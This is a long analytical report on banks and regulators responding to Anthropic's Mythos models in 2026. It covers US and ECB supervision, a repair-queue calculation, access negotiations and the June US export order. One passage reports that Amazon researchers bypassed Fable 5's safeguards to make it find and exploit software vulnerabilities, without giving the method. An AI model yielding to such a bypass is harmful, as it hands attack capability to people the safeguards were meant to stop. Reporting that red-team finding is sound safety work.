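On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. Dimon was invited but could not come. Regulators class all these banks as systemically important, meaning that one bank's failure could endanger the wider financial system.

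Anonymous sources in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) said the officials raised no specific threat to any bank, but told the executives to take the model seriously and encouraged them to run it against their own systems. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, later called the meeting appropriate and said there was a sense of urgency.

The main criticism concerns how the officials gave the warning. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that the meeting produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement". The claim that there was no public statement may be too strong, since Memo Daily's *Mythos Found Your Bank's Flaws* reports that the Treasury said it was pushing banks to anticipate such developments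 and planned further meetings. But such a general comment does not tell banks that were not at the meeting what the others heard.

Shah is partly concerned about what would happen if one of the banks later suffered a serious attack. Under Delaware company law, directors can be personally liable if they fail to maintain a system for noticing serious warnings, or ignore the warnings it produces. A court might have to decide whether the officials' remarks counted as such a warning, with no agreed account of what they said. The lack of an agreed account would also make it harder for a bank to show that it had told investors enough about its risks, or that its security was reasonable given what it knew.

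Shah proposes that regulators set out in advance what would justify such a meeting and which institutions must attend. Afterwards, regulators would give attendees a confidential written summary, which each bank would pass to its board's risk committee and act on. Shah acknowledges the objection that officials speak more freely when nothing they say can later become evidence or a precedent. A confidential summary would only partly address this, because officials would still be wary of writing down a half-formed judgement about a new model. The proposal still seems worthwhile for banks that were not at the meeting. In May, Amodei, whose company had briefed the government, described the arrangements as "a bit of an ad hoc process" that "almost mimics regulation, but lacks consistency".

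### An illustrative repair queue

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates why a better model may not quickly make a bank safer.

Suppose a scan produces 500 findings. Engineers check them and find that 300 are real flaws and 200 are false alarms. The bank can test and install 25 fixes a week, so it needs 12 weeks to clear the queue (300 ÷ 25). The table varies these numbers and leaves out the time spent checking.

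| Case | Findings | Real flaws | Fixes a week | Weeks to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 300 | 25 | 12 |
| Same flaws, half the false alarms | 400 | 300 | 25 | 12 |
| Same number of findings, more of them real | 500 | 400 | 25 | 16 |
| Twice as many findings and flaws | 1,000 | 600 | 25 | 24 |
| Twice as many of both, twice the repair capacity | 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 12 |
| Original scan, twice the repair capacity | 500 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
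| Original scan, less repair capacity | 500 | 300 | 10 | 30 |

Halving the false alarms saves no time in the table because repair is the bottleneck. It would save time if the same engineers did both jobs. Suppose they can either check 100 findings or install 25 fixes in a week. The original scan then takes five weeks to check and 12 to repair, for a total of 17. With half the false alarms, the total falls to 16. Checking takes up a larger share of the time when most findings are false. If the scan had produced 2,000 findings, with the same 300 real flaws among them, checking alone would take 20 weeks.

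Finding more flaws lengthens the repair queue, but those flaws were already in the software. Once a bank knows about them, it can repair the most dangerous first, or switch off a vulnerable feature until a fix is ready. If 25 of the 300 additional flaws are serious and the bank can tell which ones, it can repair all 25 in the first week. If it can't tell, or if the new flaws are no worse than those already in the queue, the better model has mostly made the queue longer.

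The order in which a bank repairs vulnerabilities could therefore matter more than how many are waiting. *Patchmageddon* (Cembalest, 2026), a paper from JPMorgan's asset-management business written with help from the bank's security chief, cites data from a tracking service showing that attackers exploit 1.5–2% of published vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, they would exploit only about five or six of the 300. But the figure covers published vulnerabilities, many of them in widely used products, and may be a poor guide to a bank's private code. The rate could also rise as attackers get better models.

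One of Reuters' sources said banks expected to test continually from now on, so new flaws will keep joining the queue. If scans confirm 20 new flaws a week and the bank repairs 25, the queue shrinks by five a week, and the original 300 flaws take 60 weeks to clear. At 30 new flaws a week, the queue grows. A model that only finds flaws can therefore leave a bank with a growing queue, but if it also writes and tests repairs, it can help the bank fix flaws faster than new ones are found.

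A bank can fix flaws faster by testing less, but more of the fixes are then likely to fail. If one fix in 100 causes an outage, clearing 300 flaws causes about three outages. If lighter testing doubles the speed but raises the failure rate to three in 100, the bank finishes in six weeks instead of twelve, with about nine outages. Tal Kollender of the security company Remedio says in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that a hurried patch can have unexpected effects, and the bank then has to undo it and wait for the supplier while it remains exposed.

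Banks need more preparation to install fixes faster without cutting tests. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a bank needs a complete, current inventory of its devices and applications, enough trained people to test and install repairs, and a way to track what it has done. Sumeet Chabria of the consultancy ThoughtLinks told American Banker that banks should hire engineers who can automate repair instead of more security analysts, and should prepare because the repair budget may double. Chabria sells advice to banks, but the hiring advice is reasonable because more analysts would shorten only the checking stage, which is rarely the longest part of the queue.

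### Smaller banks

Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's best widely available model at the time, and Reuters lists the price as a barrier for smaller banks. One of its sources added that these banks lacked the processing power to use the model. That is puzzling, because Mythos runs on machines belonging to Anthropic or a cloud company. The more likely obstacle is the fixed cost of the people and tools needed to prepare the code, check the findings and install the repairs. Even in the British government trial, the experts' time probably cost far more than the £13,000 spent on tokens.

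Small banks also control less of their software. Many buy their core systems, which record accounts and process transactions, from one of three large suppliers: Fiserv, Jack Henry and FIS. Jack Henry serves 21% of US banks and FIS 9%, according to figures the Kansas City Fed published in 2024. *Adapting to the Digital Age*, from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, describes a 2021 survey in which more than half of the 213 community banks that answered the question relied solely on their core supplier for digital banking support.

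If Jack Henry repairs a flaw in a shared system, it can protect hundreds of banks that would never have found the flaw themselves, but if the company is slow, they all have to wait. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell, a small US bank, argued to American Banker that small banks can compete by deciding faster, because when a model can find flaws in three hours, a bank that can act in three hours has an advantage. That is true of software the bank runs itself, but Hildebrand also said that most of a bank's exposure lies with its core processor and other suppliers, where conversations about the problem had "barely started".

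Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), argue that AI has made waiting more dangerous for "trailing-edge organisations", their term for firms that depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Such a firm may have reasonably assumed that it was not worth an attacker's time. Murphy and Stone argue that this assumption is now less safe because AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so more firms become worth attacking. AI also lets attackers build exploits sooner, so catching up with today's best defenders would no longer be enough. Their argument, made months before Mythos, concerns incentives, and they did not measure attacks on banks. It fits a small bank that runs its own ageing systems better than one whose supplier does most of the patching, though the supplier may itself be a trailing-edge organisation.

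Large banks can pass on some of what they learn. Dimon said in May that the big banks were working together and "trying to inform other banks where we are", Banking Dive reported. A warning about a flaw in a shared library or a supplier's product could be very valuable to a small bank, but a flaw in JPMorgan's private code is useful to others only as an example of what to look for. Unpatched flaws are the hardest to share, because each additional bank that learns the details makes a leak more likely. In her letter, Waters asked the six banks how they were sharing vulnerabilities and solutions with other US institutions.

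Some banks without access to Claude Mythos complained in April that JPMorgan might have gained an advantage, according to Sims and colleagues. Dimon has said that other banks should get Mythos, carefully. In July he denied that the government had limited its release to keep small banks out, and said the limits were meant to control a dangerous tool (FStech, *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’*). Small banks were at a disadvantage whatever the intention, although later access tiers and security products built on these models have reduced it.

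### The dispute over cost

In November, Dimon compared using frontier models for cyber defence to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", as worded in PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). The Financial Times reported the remark on 6 December, citing people familiar with the matter. In *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头*, a Chinese account of that report, 董 (2026) adds that Dimon spoke days after a major outage in JPMorgan's consumer business, but does not give its cause.

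The heads of two other large banks said anonymously that they too resented paying for frontier models to repair weaknesses the technology had exposed. An executive at a large US bank expected the cost of updating systems to exceed the savings the bank had promised from AI. 董 gives no figure for what any bank pays Anthropic or OpenAI. The account's estimate of $25 billion for the industry worldwide covers a separate project, replacing banks' encryption in a hurry.

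Model fees are probably a small part of the total cost. Suppose a bank's scans use 10 billion input tokens and one billion output tokens, far more than the British teams' spending would have bought. That would cost $375,000 at Mythos Preview's prices, or $120,000 at the current prices for Mythos 5.2. A KPMG survey cited by CIO Dive put banks' projected AI spending over 12 months at $177 million, presumably for each bank. Even if the token count were ten times higher, most of the cost would come from engineers' time, testing, downtime and replacing old systems.

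Dimon's comparison is therefore only partly fair. The developers built tools that make flaws in the banks' software easier to exploit, and they now earn money from the defence, but they did not create those flaws, and some of the repairs were overdue. 董 reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic has taken steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", including delaying the release of Mythos to allow more defensive work. This answers the charge that the company put profit first, but doesn't settle who should pay for the repairs. Anthropic's Mike Krieger had told Reuters in May that prices should be low enough to encourage use and high enough to fund the business.

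Banks have less bargaining power when buying AI for cyber defence than in the rest of their AI spending. According to 董, one chief executive said the bank had moved to cheaper models for almost everything except the weaknesses in its cyber defences that frontier labs had exposed. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI may still hold prices down, but a lower price per token saves little for a bank whose main expense is repair work.

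## Euro-area banks: a duty to defend without the strongest tools

In spring 2026, large US banks were using Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems, but euro-area banks could not buy it. Their supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB), still expected them to prepare for attacks by such models. On 13 May, Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board, said that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" and that it made acting at once even more critical, according to Burger and Becker in *ECB Urges Banks to Quickly Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*.

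The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. It can press them to fix known weaknesses, spend more on security and report on their progress, but it can't make a US company sell them a model. So while European officials tried to negotiate access, the ECB told banks what to do without it.

### The access talks

Europe's first complaints were partly about competition. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said that all relevant institutions should have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). For a few days European banks seemed likely to get access soon. Reuters' *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) cited anonymous sources who expected the banks to have the model within days or weeks.

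Michael Theurer, Nagel's colleague at the Bundesbank, concluded that Europe needed to ask the US government as well as Anthropic for access to Mythos. In Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026), he called on the European Commission and national governments to make an official request. *Banks worried* quotes his concern that banks without the model could not test which of their vulnerabilities it would find.

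According to Burger and Becker, ECB president Christine Lagarde said in early May that the ECB was studying defences against attacks guided by Mythos but was at a disadvantage because it had no access to the model. Euro-area finance ministers also demanded access. On 4 May the European commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis confirmed that the EU was talking to Anthropic about testing banks and companies for the kinds of flaws Mythos finds. By mid-May, Spanish officials were indicating that the talks had stalled, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*.

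Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its own new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, responded that the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and that the Commission would then ensure it got access to Mythos if needed. He was threatening regulatory inspection, which would not have given any bank access to the model.

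As a substitute for access to Mythos, the ECB planned to ask US banks that had the model to share what they had learned with European competitors, ahead of a meeting with banks in May. It had some standing to ask, since it supervises the European units of several of those US banks. BNP Paribas, the largest euro-area bank, began helping the French company Mistral develop a European counterpart to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

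Anthropic made its first real concession at the start of June, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that it would let ENISA into Project Glasswing. The wider expansion a day later included organisations in at least six euro-area countries. *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* (Angeloni, 2026) lists France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. But ENISA had received only an offer. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides still had to agree terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Some of the delay therefore came from European caution about the supplier, which is reasonable for an agency that would be looking for flaws in sensitive systems.

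Later in June, a US export-control order interrupted the process. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA lost its access, while some of Anthropic's early testers, such as Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, kept the preview version. It isn't clear that ENISA had begun using the model by then. The suspension ended on 30 June, but euro-area banks were still excluded from Mythos a week later, according to Canepa in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. In July, Anthropic said it had begun supplying Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States and was coordinating further access with the US government (Reuters, carried by Euronext).

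The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. The agency did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI had moved faster. ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber and was testing GPT-6 Astra, Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

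Five months of talks secured access for only one EU agency, ENISA. It can use the models to learn what attackers may soon be able to do and to look for flaws in widely used software, which would help banks indirectly. But ENISA has no reason to hold banks' private code, which is the code banks most need to search themselves. Since October, banks have been able to apply to Anthropic themselves, but it is unclear how many in the euro area have obtained access.

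### What DORA requires, and what it cannot provide

DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for financial firms, is the main legal basis for what the ECB asks of banks on cybersecurity. It applies whether or not a bank has advanced AI. Its central requirement is that banks manage technology risk. According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), a bank's board must approve a framework for assessing and detecting threats and responding to incidents. In practice, the bank has to know what systems it runs, keep them secure and be able to restore them.

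DORA also requires regular testing, and some of the larger institutions must let testers imitate real attackers against their live systems at least every three years. The rules do not require an AI model, so a bank can comply with conventional tools and expert testers. But if the testers imitate last year's attackers, the bank may learn little about what an attacker could do to it with a frontier model.

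The remaining duties concern suppliers. Supervisors can use banks' registers of technology suppliers to see how many banks depend on the same company. The ESRB points out that some institutions are exempt from keeping a register, so the count is incomplete. The registers also cover only existing contracts, so they don't show which banks were refused access to a model.

A bank must have an exit plan for any service that supports a critical or important function, so that it can leave the supplier without disrupting its business. Whether this applies to a foreign model depends on how the bank uses it. If its security team relied on Mythos to check every change to a payment system, the June suspension would have forced it to find another method immediately. A bank that used the model only for occasional code review could reasonably argue that no critical function depended on it. Each bank has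 to make this judgement for itself, and its supervisor may disagree.

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and markets, directly oversee the technology suppliers they have designated as critical to the financial sector. According to the ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), they have asked relevant suppliers how they are dealing with frontier AI and will cover it in their 2027 examinations. They are checking whether the services banks already buy are resilient.

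DORA regulates what a bank must do and what its contracts with suppliers must contain, but it doesn't oblige a developer to sell the bank a model. Even a European duty to sell would have conflicted with the US order in June, and an American company would probably have obeyed its own government. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers whose models are on the EU market or whose models' output is used there, including duties to supply technical documentation and protect the models against attack. These duties help regulators assess a model, but they don't entitle customers to use it.

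The Commission has so far responded with guidance. In July the European Commission (2026) said it would work with ENISA on a "blueprint for structured access" to advanced AI for cybersecurity. The blueprint, which Linklaters says is due by the end of the year, will explain how developers can grant access to European organisations, including companies. ENISA and Anthropic spent a long time on conditions for secure use, and standard terms could shorten the next negotiation, but they would not help if the developer or the US government had decided to refuse access.

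### The letter of 7 July

In a letter to bank chief executives on 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Claudia Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's supervisory board, gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan to the supervisors assigned to it. The plan had to include concrete measures, resources, the people responsible and dates. Buch also told banks to deal without delay with weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections and in a 2024 stress test of cyber resilience.

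Buch did not mention Mythos or who had access to it, and described the threat as a long-term change that did not depend on any single tool. The letter went to banks with and without access to Mythos. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reports that it covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. Three of the parent companies had access to Mythos, and Citigroup reportedly did too.

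In the short term, banks were to speed up patching, improve their monitoring and check whether their suppliers could keep pace. According to Buch's annex, banks should have enough staff to handle larger and more frequent batches of patches, and procedures for making emergency changes without endangering stability. They should write these expectations into their contracts with suppliers, because a bank remains fully accountable for services it has outsourced. AI scanning tools may complement this work "where appropriate", after the bank has assessed their benefits and risks.

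Buch also set an order for repairs. A bank first has to identify its systems, including open-source parts and software from other companies. It should then repair the equipment at the edge of its network and anything reachable from the internet, followed by cloud systems and its own data centres, where it should concentrate on critical internal systems and security tools. The order makes sense when a bank can't repair everything at once, because an attacker from outside has to get through the exposed systems first. It is less suited to an attack that begins with a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier, and Buch reminded banks that threats can come from inside.

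The longer-term demands are more expensive. Banks should replace systems that their makers no longer support or, where that isn't feasible, protect them with extra controls. They should divide their networks into sections, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others, and check users and devices continuously instead of trusting whatever is already inside. They should also rehearse for the loss of a cloud service and for fast attacks through unknown flaws, and set up secure channels for warning each other about vulnerabilities.

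In return, the ECB reduced some of its demands. It postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027 and offered to consider, case by case, adjusting inspections or the follow-up to less urgent findings. This was useful because supervision takes up the time of the people who repair systems. The ESRB acknowledges in its July report that rules on testing and managing changes, although necessary, may slow defenders down.

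The letter created no new law, and Buch attached no penalty to a poor plan. Supervisors can still follow up through their regular review of each bank, which sets its prudential requirements, such as how much capital it must hold. A month earlier Angeloni, a former member of the ECB's supervisory board, had proposed something more ambitious, a one-off check of the banks led by the ECB, with a short deadline and, if possible, technical help from Anthropic. Banks would also share the solutions they developed. The check could have revealed actual flaws, whereas an action plan mainly describes what a bank intends to do. But it would have depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and on 7 July the banks still had no access.

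### Which defences need a frontier model?

As a check on Elderson's argument, the table sorts the main items on Buch's list by whether a bank could do them without a model like Mythos.

| Task | Does it need a frontier model? |
|---|---|
| Listing systems and their open-source parts | No |
| Disconnecting systems that need not face the internet | No |
| Installing published patches | No, but it needs staff, testing and downtime |
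| Limiting permissions and dividing the network | No |
| Backups, recovery and crisis exercises | No |
| Watching logs and network traffic | No, though AI can help sort the alerts |
| Searching the bank's own code for flaws | Partly: weaker models and experts can find many |
| Proving that a suspected flaw is exploitable | Often, if the bank lacks enough experts |
| Finding out what a Mythos-class attacker could do to the bank | Yes, or a model of similar ability |

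European banks can do most of the work on this list without a special model, and they still have much of it to do. The ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies in cybersecurity and technology risk at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The 92% counts any bank with a deficiency, so it is a poor guide to how many could suffer a serious attack. Banks would still have to install the patches if they had access to Mythos, as the US banks found.

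The argument is weaker for software a bank has written itself. Suppose a payment program contains an error that lets one customer approve another customer's transfer. No supplier will send a patch, because only the bank has the code. An engineer or an ordinary AI model may find the error, but if neither does, the bank can only try to limit the damage. A cap on transfers could reduce the loss, a second approval could block the payment, and good monitoring could reveal the pattern after a few attempts. A bank with a stronger model might have found and fixed the error before anyone exploited it.

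The ESAs also suggest keeping source code confidential so that attackers can't simply give it to a model. This slows attackers down but is only a partial defence, because models can also test finished programs without their source.

Elderson's demands also make a good model more useful. He wants banks and their contractors to quickly fix even minor flaws that they used to leave for longer update cycles. A bank that can't fix them all needs to know which ones an attacker could combine, and without a frontier model it may spend its limited repair time on the wrong ones.

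So Elderson is right that banks had more than enough to do, and that a bank which can't search for unknown flaws should put more effort into containing an attack. But this doesn't answer Theurer's complaint. A bank could follow every instruction in the letter and still not know how it would fare against a model it had never been able to test. Nor does it answer Nagel's, because European banks faced the new threat without a tool that some competitors could use to reduce it.

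### A different approach in Washington and London

Canepa reported that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England both took a softer approach on the day of Buch's letter. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called the ECB's warning sensible but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring institutions together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. The Bank of England has long given firm advice on cyber defence without setting public deadlines.

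Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" on lower-risk uses of AI. She was talking mainly about how banks adopt AI, not how they defend themselves against it, so the contrast with the ECB is less direct than it looks. But US regulators had set no formal expectations on the cyber threat by late May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

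Access to Mythos explains some of the difference. In April US officials could encourage the largest banks to run it on their own systems, whereas the banks supervised by the ECB had no such tool. But access can't be the full explanation, because most large British banks also lacked the model and Bailey still avoided deadlines. The ECB gave every bank the same published text, while some American banks had to find out what officials had said at a private meeting in April. However, the ECB's method takes time and produces paperwork, and a bank can write a thorough plan while its backlog of repairs grows.

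The ECB had promised to compare the plans and tell banks what it found. On 7 December, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Buch said that supervisors were still reviewing the plans and would share their findings and examples of good practice, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether the letter has made banks patch faster.

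### Access as leverage

The ESRB addressed the question that Buch left out. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, and on 7 July it published a formal warning alongside the ECB's letter. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) calls for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models. It does not specify who should provide the access or what the EU should do if a developer refuses.

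The ESRB's longer July report, which the ECB helped shape through its seat on the board, identifies three asymmetries. Countries whose companies build the models have an advantage over those that have to ask for access. Attackers gain more than defenders, at least for now. Well-resourced banks can cope better than poorer ones.

Access to frontier models would reduce the gap between countries, but it would do much less to reduce the gaps between attackers and defenders and between large and small banks. The ESRB expects a "decisive short to medium-term advantage for attackers", mainly because banks are slow to patch their software, and thinks the defensive benefits will arrive gradually over the next few years. It had little data on real attacks, so it based this judgement on how banks work. European banks with a frontier model would still be slow to install patches, and a small bank might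 not have the staff to use the model at all.

The warning says that giving access to only some banks or countries would fragment the EU's single market in finance. If a model were available to banks in Germany but not in Portugal, for example, customers and investors might see the German banks as safer, regardless of how well they were managed. The ESRB also fears that if investors thought banks across the EU had weaker defences, the banks' funding costs could rise and business could move elsewhere.

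Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, and the ESRB names Mistral as the only prominent one based in the EU. The ESRB says a government that controls access to the strongest models could use that control as "a coercion tool", for example by threatening to withdraw a model during an unrelated dispute. It compares this with existing restrictions on advanced chips and rare earth minerals. It also thinks governments could come to treat models with strong cyber abilities as they once treated encryption, as a technology with military uses that needs an export licence. A US company would have to comply with such a rule even if it wanted to keep its European customers.

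The June suspension looked like an early example, and the report describes it as still in force, saying that Project Glasswing has been "effectively halted" and that Anthropic has withdrawn its latest models because of US export controls. But the suspension had ended by the time the report came out in July. The ESRB's broader concern did not depend on the suspension, because euro-area banks were still waiting for access after the order ended. Still, an interruption of weeks is weaker evidence of coercion than a lasting ban would be, and the order's stated purpose was US national security. It made no demand on Europe.

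## The US export-control directive of June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The department lifted the order 18 days later, but organisations outside the United States waited longer for Mythos 5, the version meant for security work.

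### From launch to restoration

Anthropic had launched the models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing members.

The letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic's older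 models stayed available.

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, all American. News reports of the letter did not name any banks, but the list very probably included some, because Anthropic described the group as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" and several of the largest US banks already belonged to Glasswing.

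| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Available to a few Glasswing members |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for more than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted, but foreign partners still waiting |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Selected US organisations only |
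| July | Available | First deliveries outside the United States |
| 10 September | Available | European Commission confirms that ENISA has access |

The date when banks outside the United States got Mythos 5 is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, says the company was still working with the government on access for its other domestic and international partners. Euro-area banks still did not have the model on 7 July, and neither Anthropic nor any foreign bank appears to have announced a date since. Banks have been able to apply directly since October, so some may have waited about four months. Many had no access before the order, because Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to so few organisations.

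After 30 June, the export order was no longer the reason for the wait. Anthropic did not need a licence to supply a foreign bank, but it was still agreeing the expansion with the government. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, so the developer's own terms probably mattered too.

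### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which civilian goods, software and technical information need an export licence because they could also have a military use. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also tell a company privately that particular transactions need a licence, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop US firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before it publishes a wider restriction.

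Anthropic's letter covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including in the United States. It could apply inside the country because, under the "deemed exports" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil counts as an export to that person's home country. Showing a controlled design to an Indian engineer in New York can therefore require the same licence as sending it to India.

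Suppose a New York bank gives 40 engineers access to Mythos 5 through one account, and three of them are Indian citizens on work visas. Anthropic can see that a request comes from the bank, but not which engineer wrote it or what citizenship that engineer holds. For the other 37 to keep using the model, the bank would have to check everyone's citizenship and block the three from the model and any automated tool that calls it. Anthropic would need some assurance that the bank, and every other customer, had done this. It could not arrange that on a Friday evening, when the order was already in force and a mistake could lead to prosecution. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

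Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A bank with such controls would be better prepared for a similar order, but only if the developer could rely on them.

The second letter made the rule workable by listing approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that these organisations could let their foreign employees use the model. As worded, the letter would seem to let a listed American bank use Mythos 5 in its London office, while a British bank in the same city could not.

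### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

Lutnick did not explain why this required a worldwide restriction. The law cited in the letter concerns civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. According to Axios, the administration also said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, presented the order as temporary. He said he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and Fable 5 would return to general release "as soon as possible" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

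Officials may have included Mythos 5 in the order because they had a separate worry about who was using it. The problem with Fable 5 does not explain its inclusion, because Mythos 5's users already had permission to do cyber work without those safeguards. Semafor reports that officials were concerned Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecoms company. The second letter also mentions "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches someone other than its approved user.

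Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. Its tests showed that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, but every model Anthropic tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

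Anthropic was judging its own product, but outsiders could repeat the comparison because most of the other models were on sale. It also says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the bypass alone was a weak reason for a worldwide ban. The best argument for acting immediately is that on 12 June officials could not know whether the researchers had found a minor gap or the first of several, and nobody can recall an exploit once an attacker has it. But that is a better argument for a brief pause while experts checked the report than for leaving organisations that used Mythos 5 defensively without it for two weeks.

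Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after it sought to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that eventually "a government takes you at your word". The punishment theory became less convincing on 26 June, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). But OpenAI was treated more gently, since it received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after launching.

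### Is using a hosted model an export?

When a bank in Paris uses Mythos 5, it sends text and gets text back, while the model stays on machines belonging to Anthropic or a cloud company. The main legal question about the order is whether this counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that until June the accepted answer was no.

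The law firm points to three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security said that using cloud software remotely is not an export unless the user also receives the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power. Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, argues more bluntly that there was no export to restrict.

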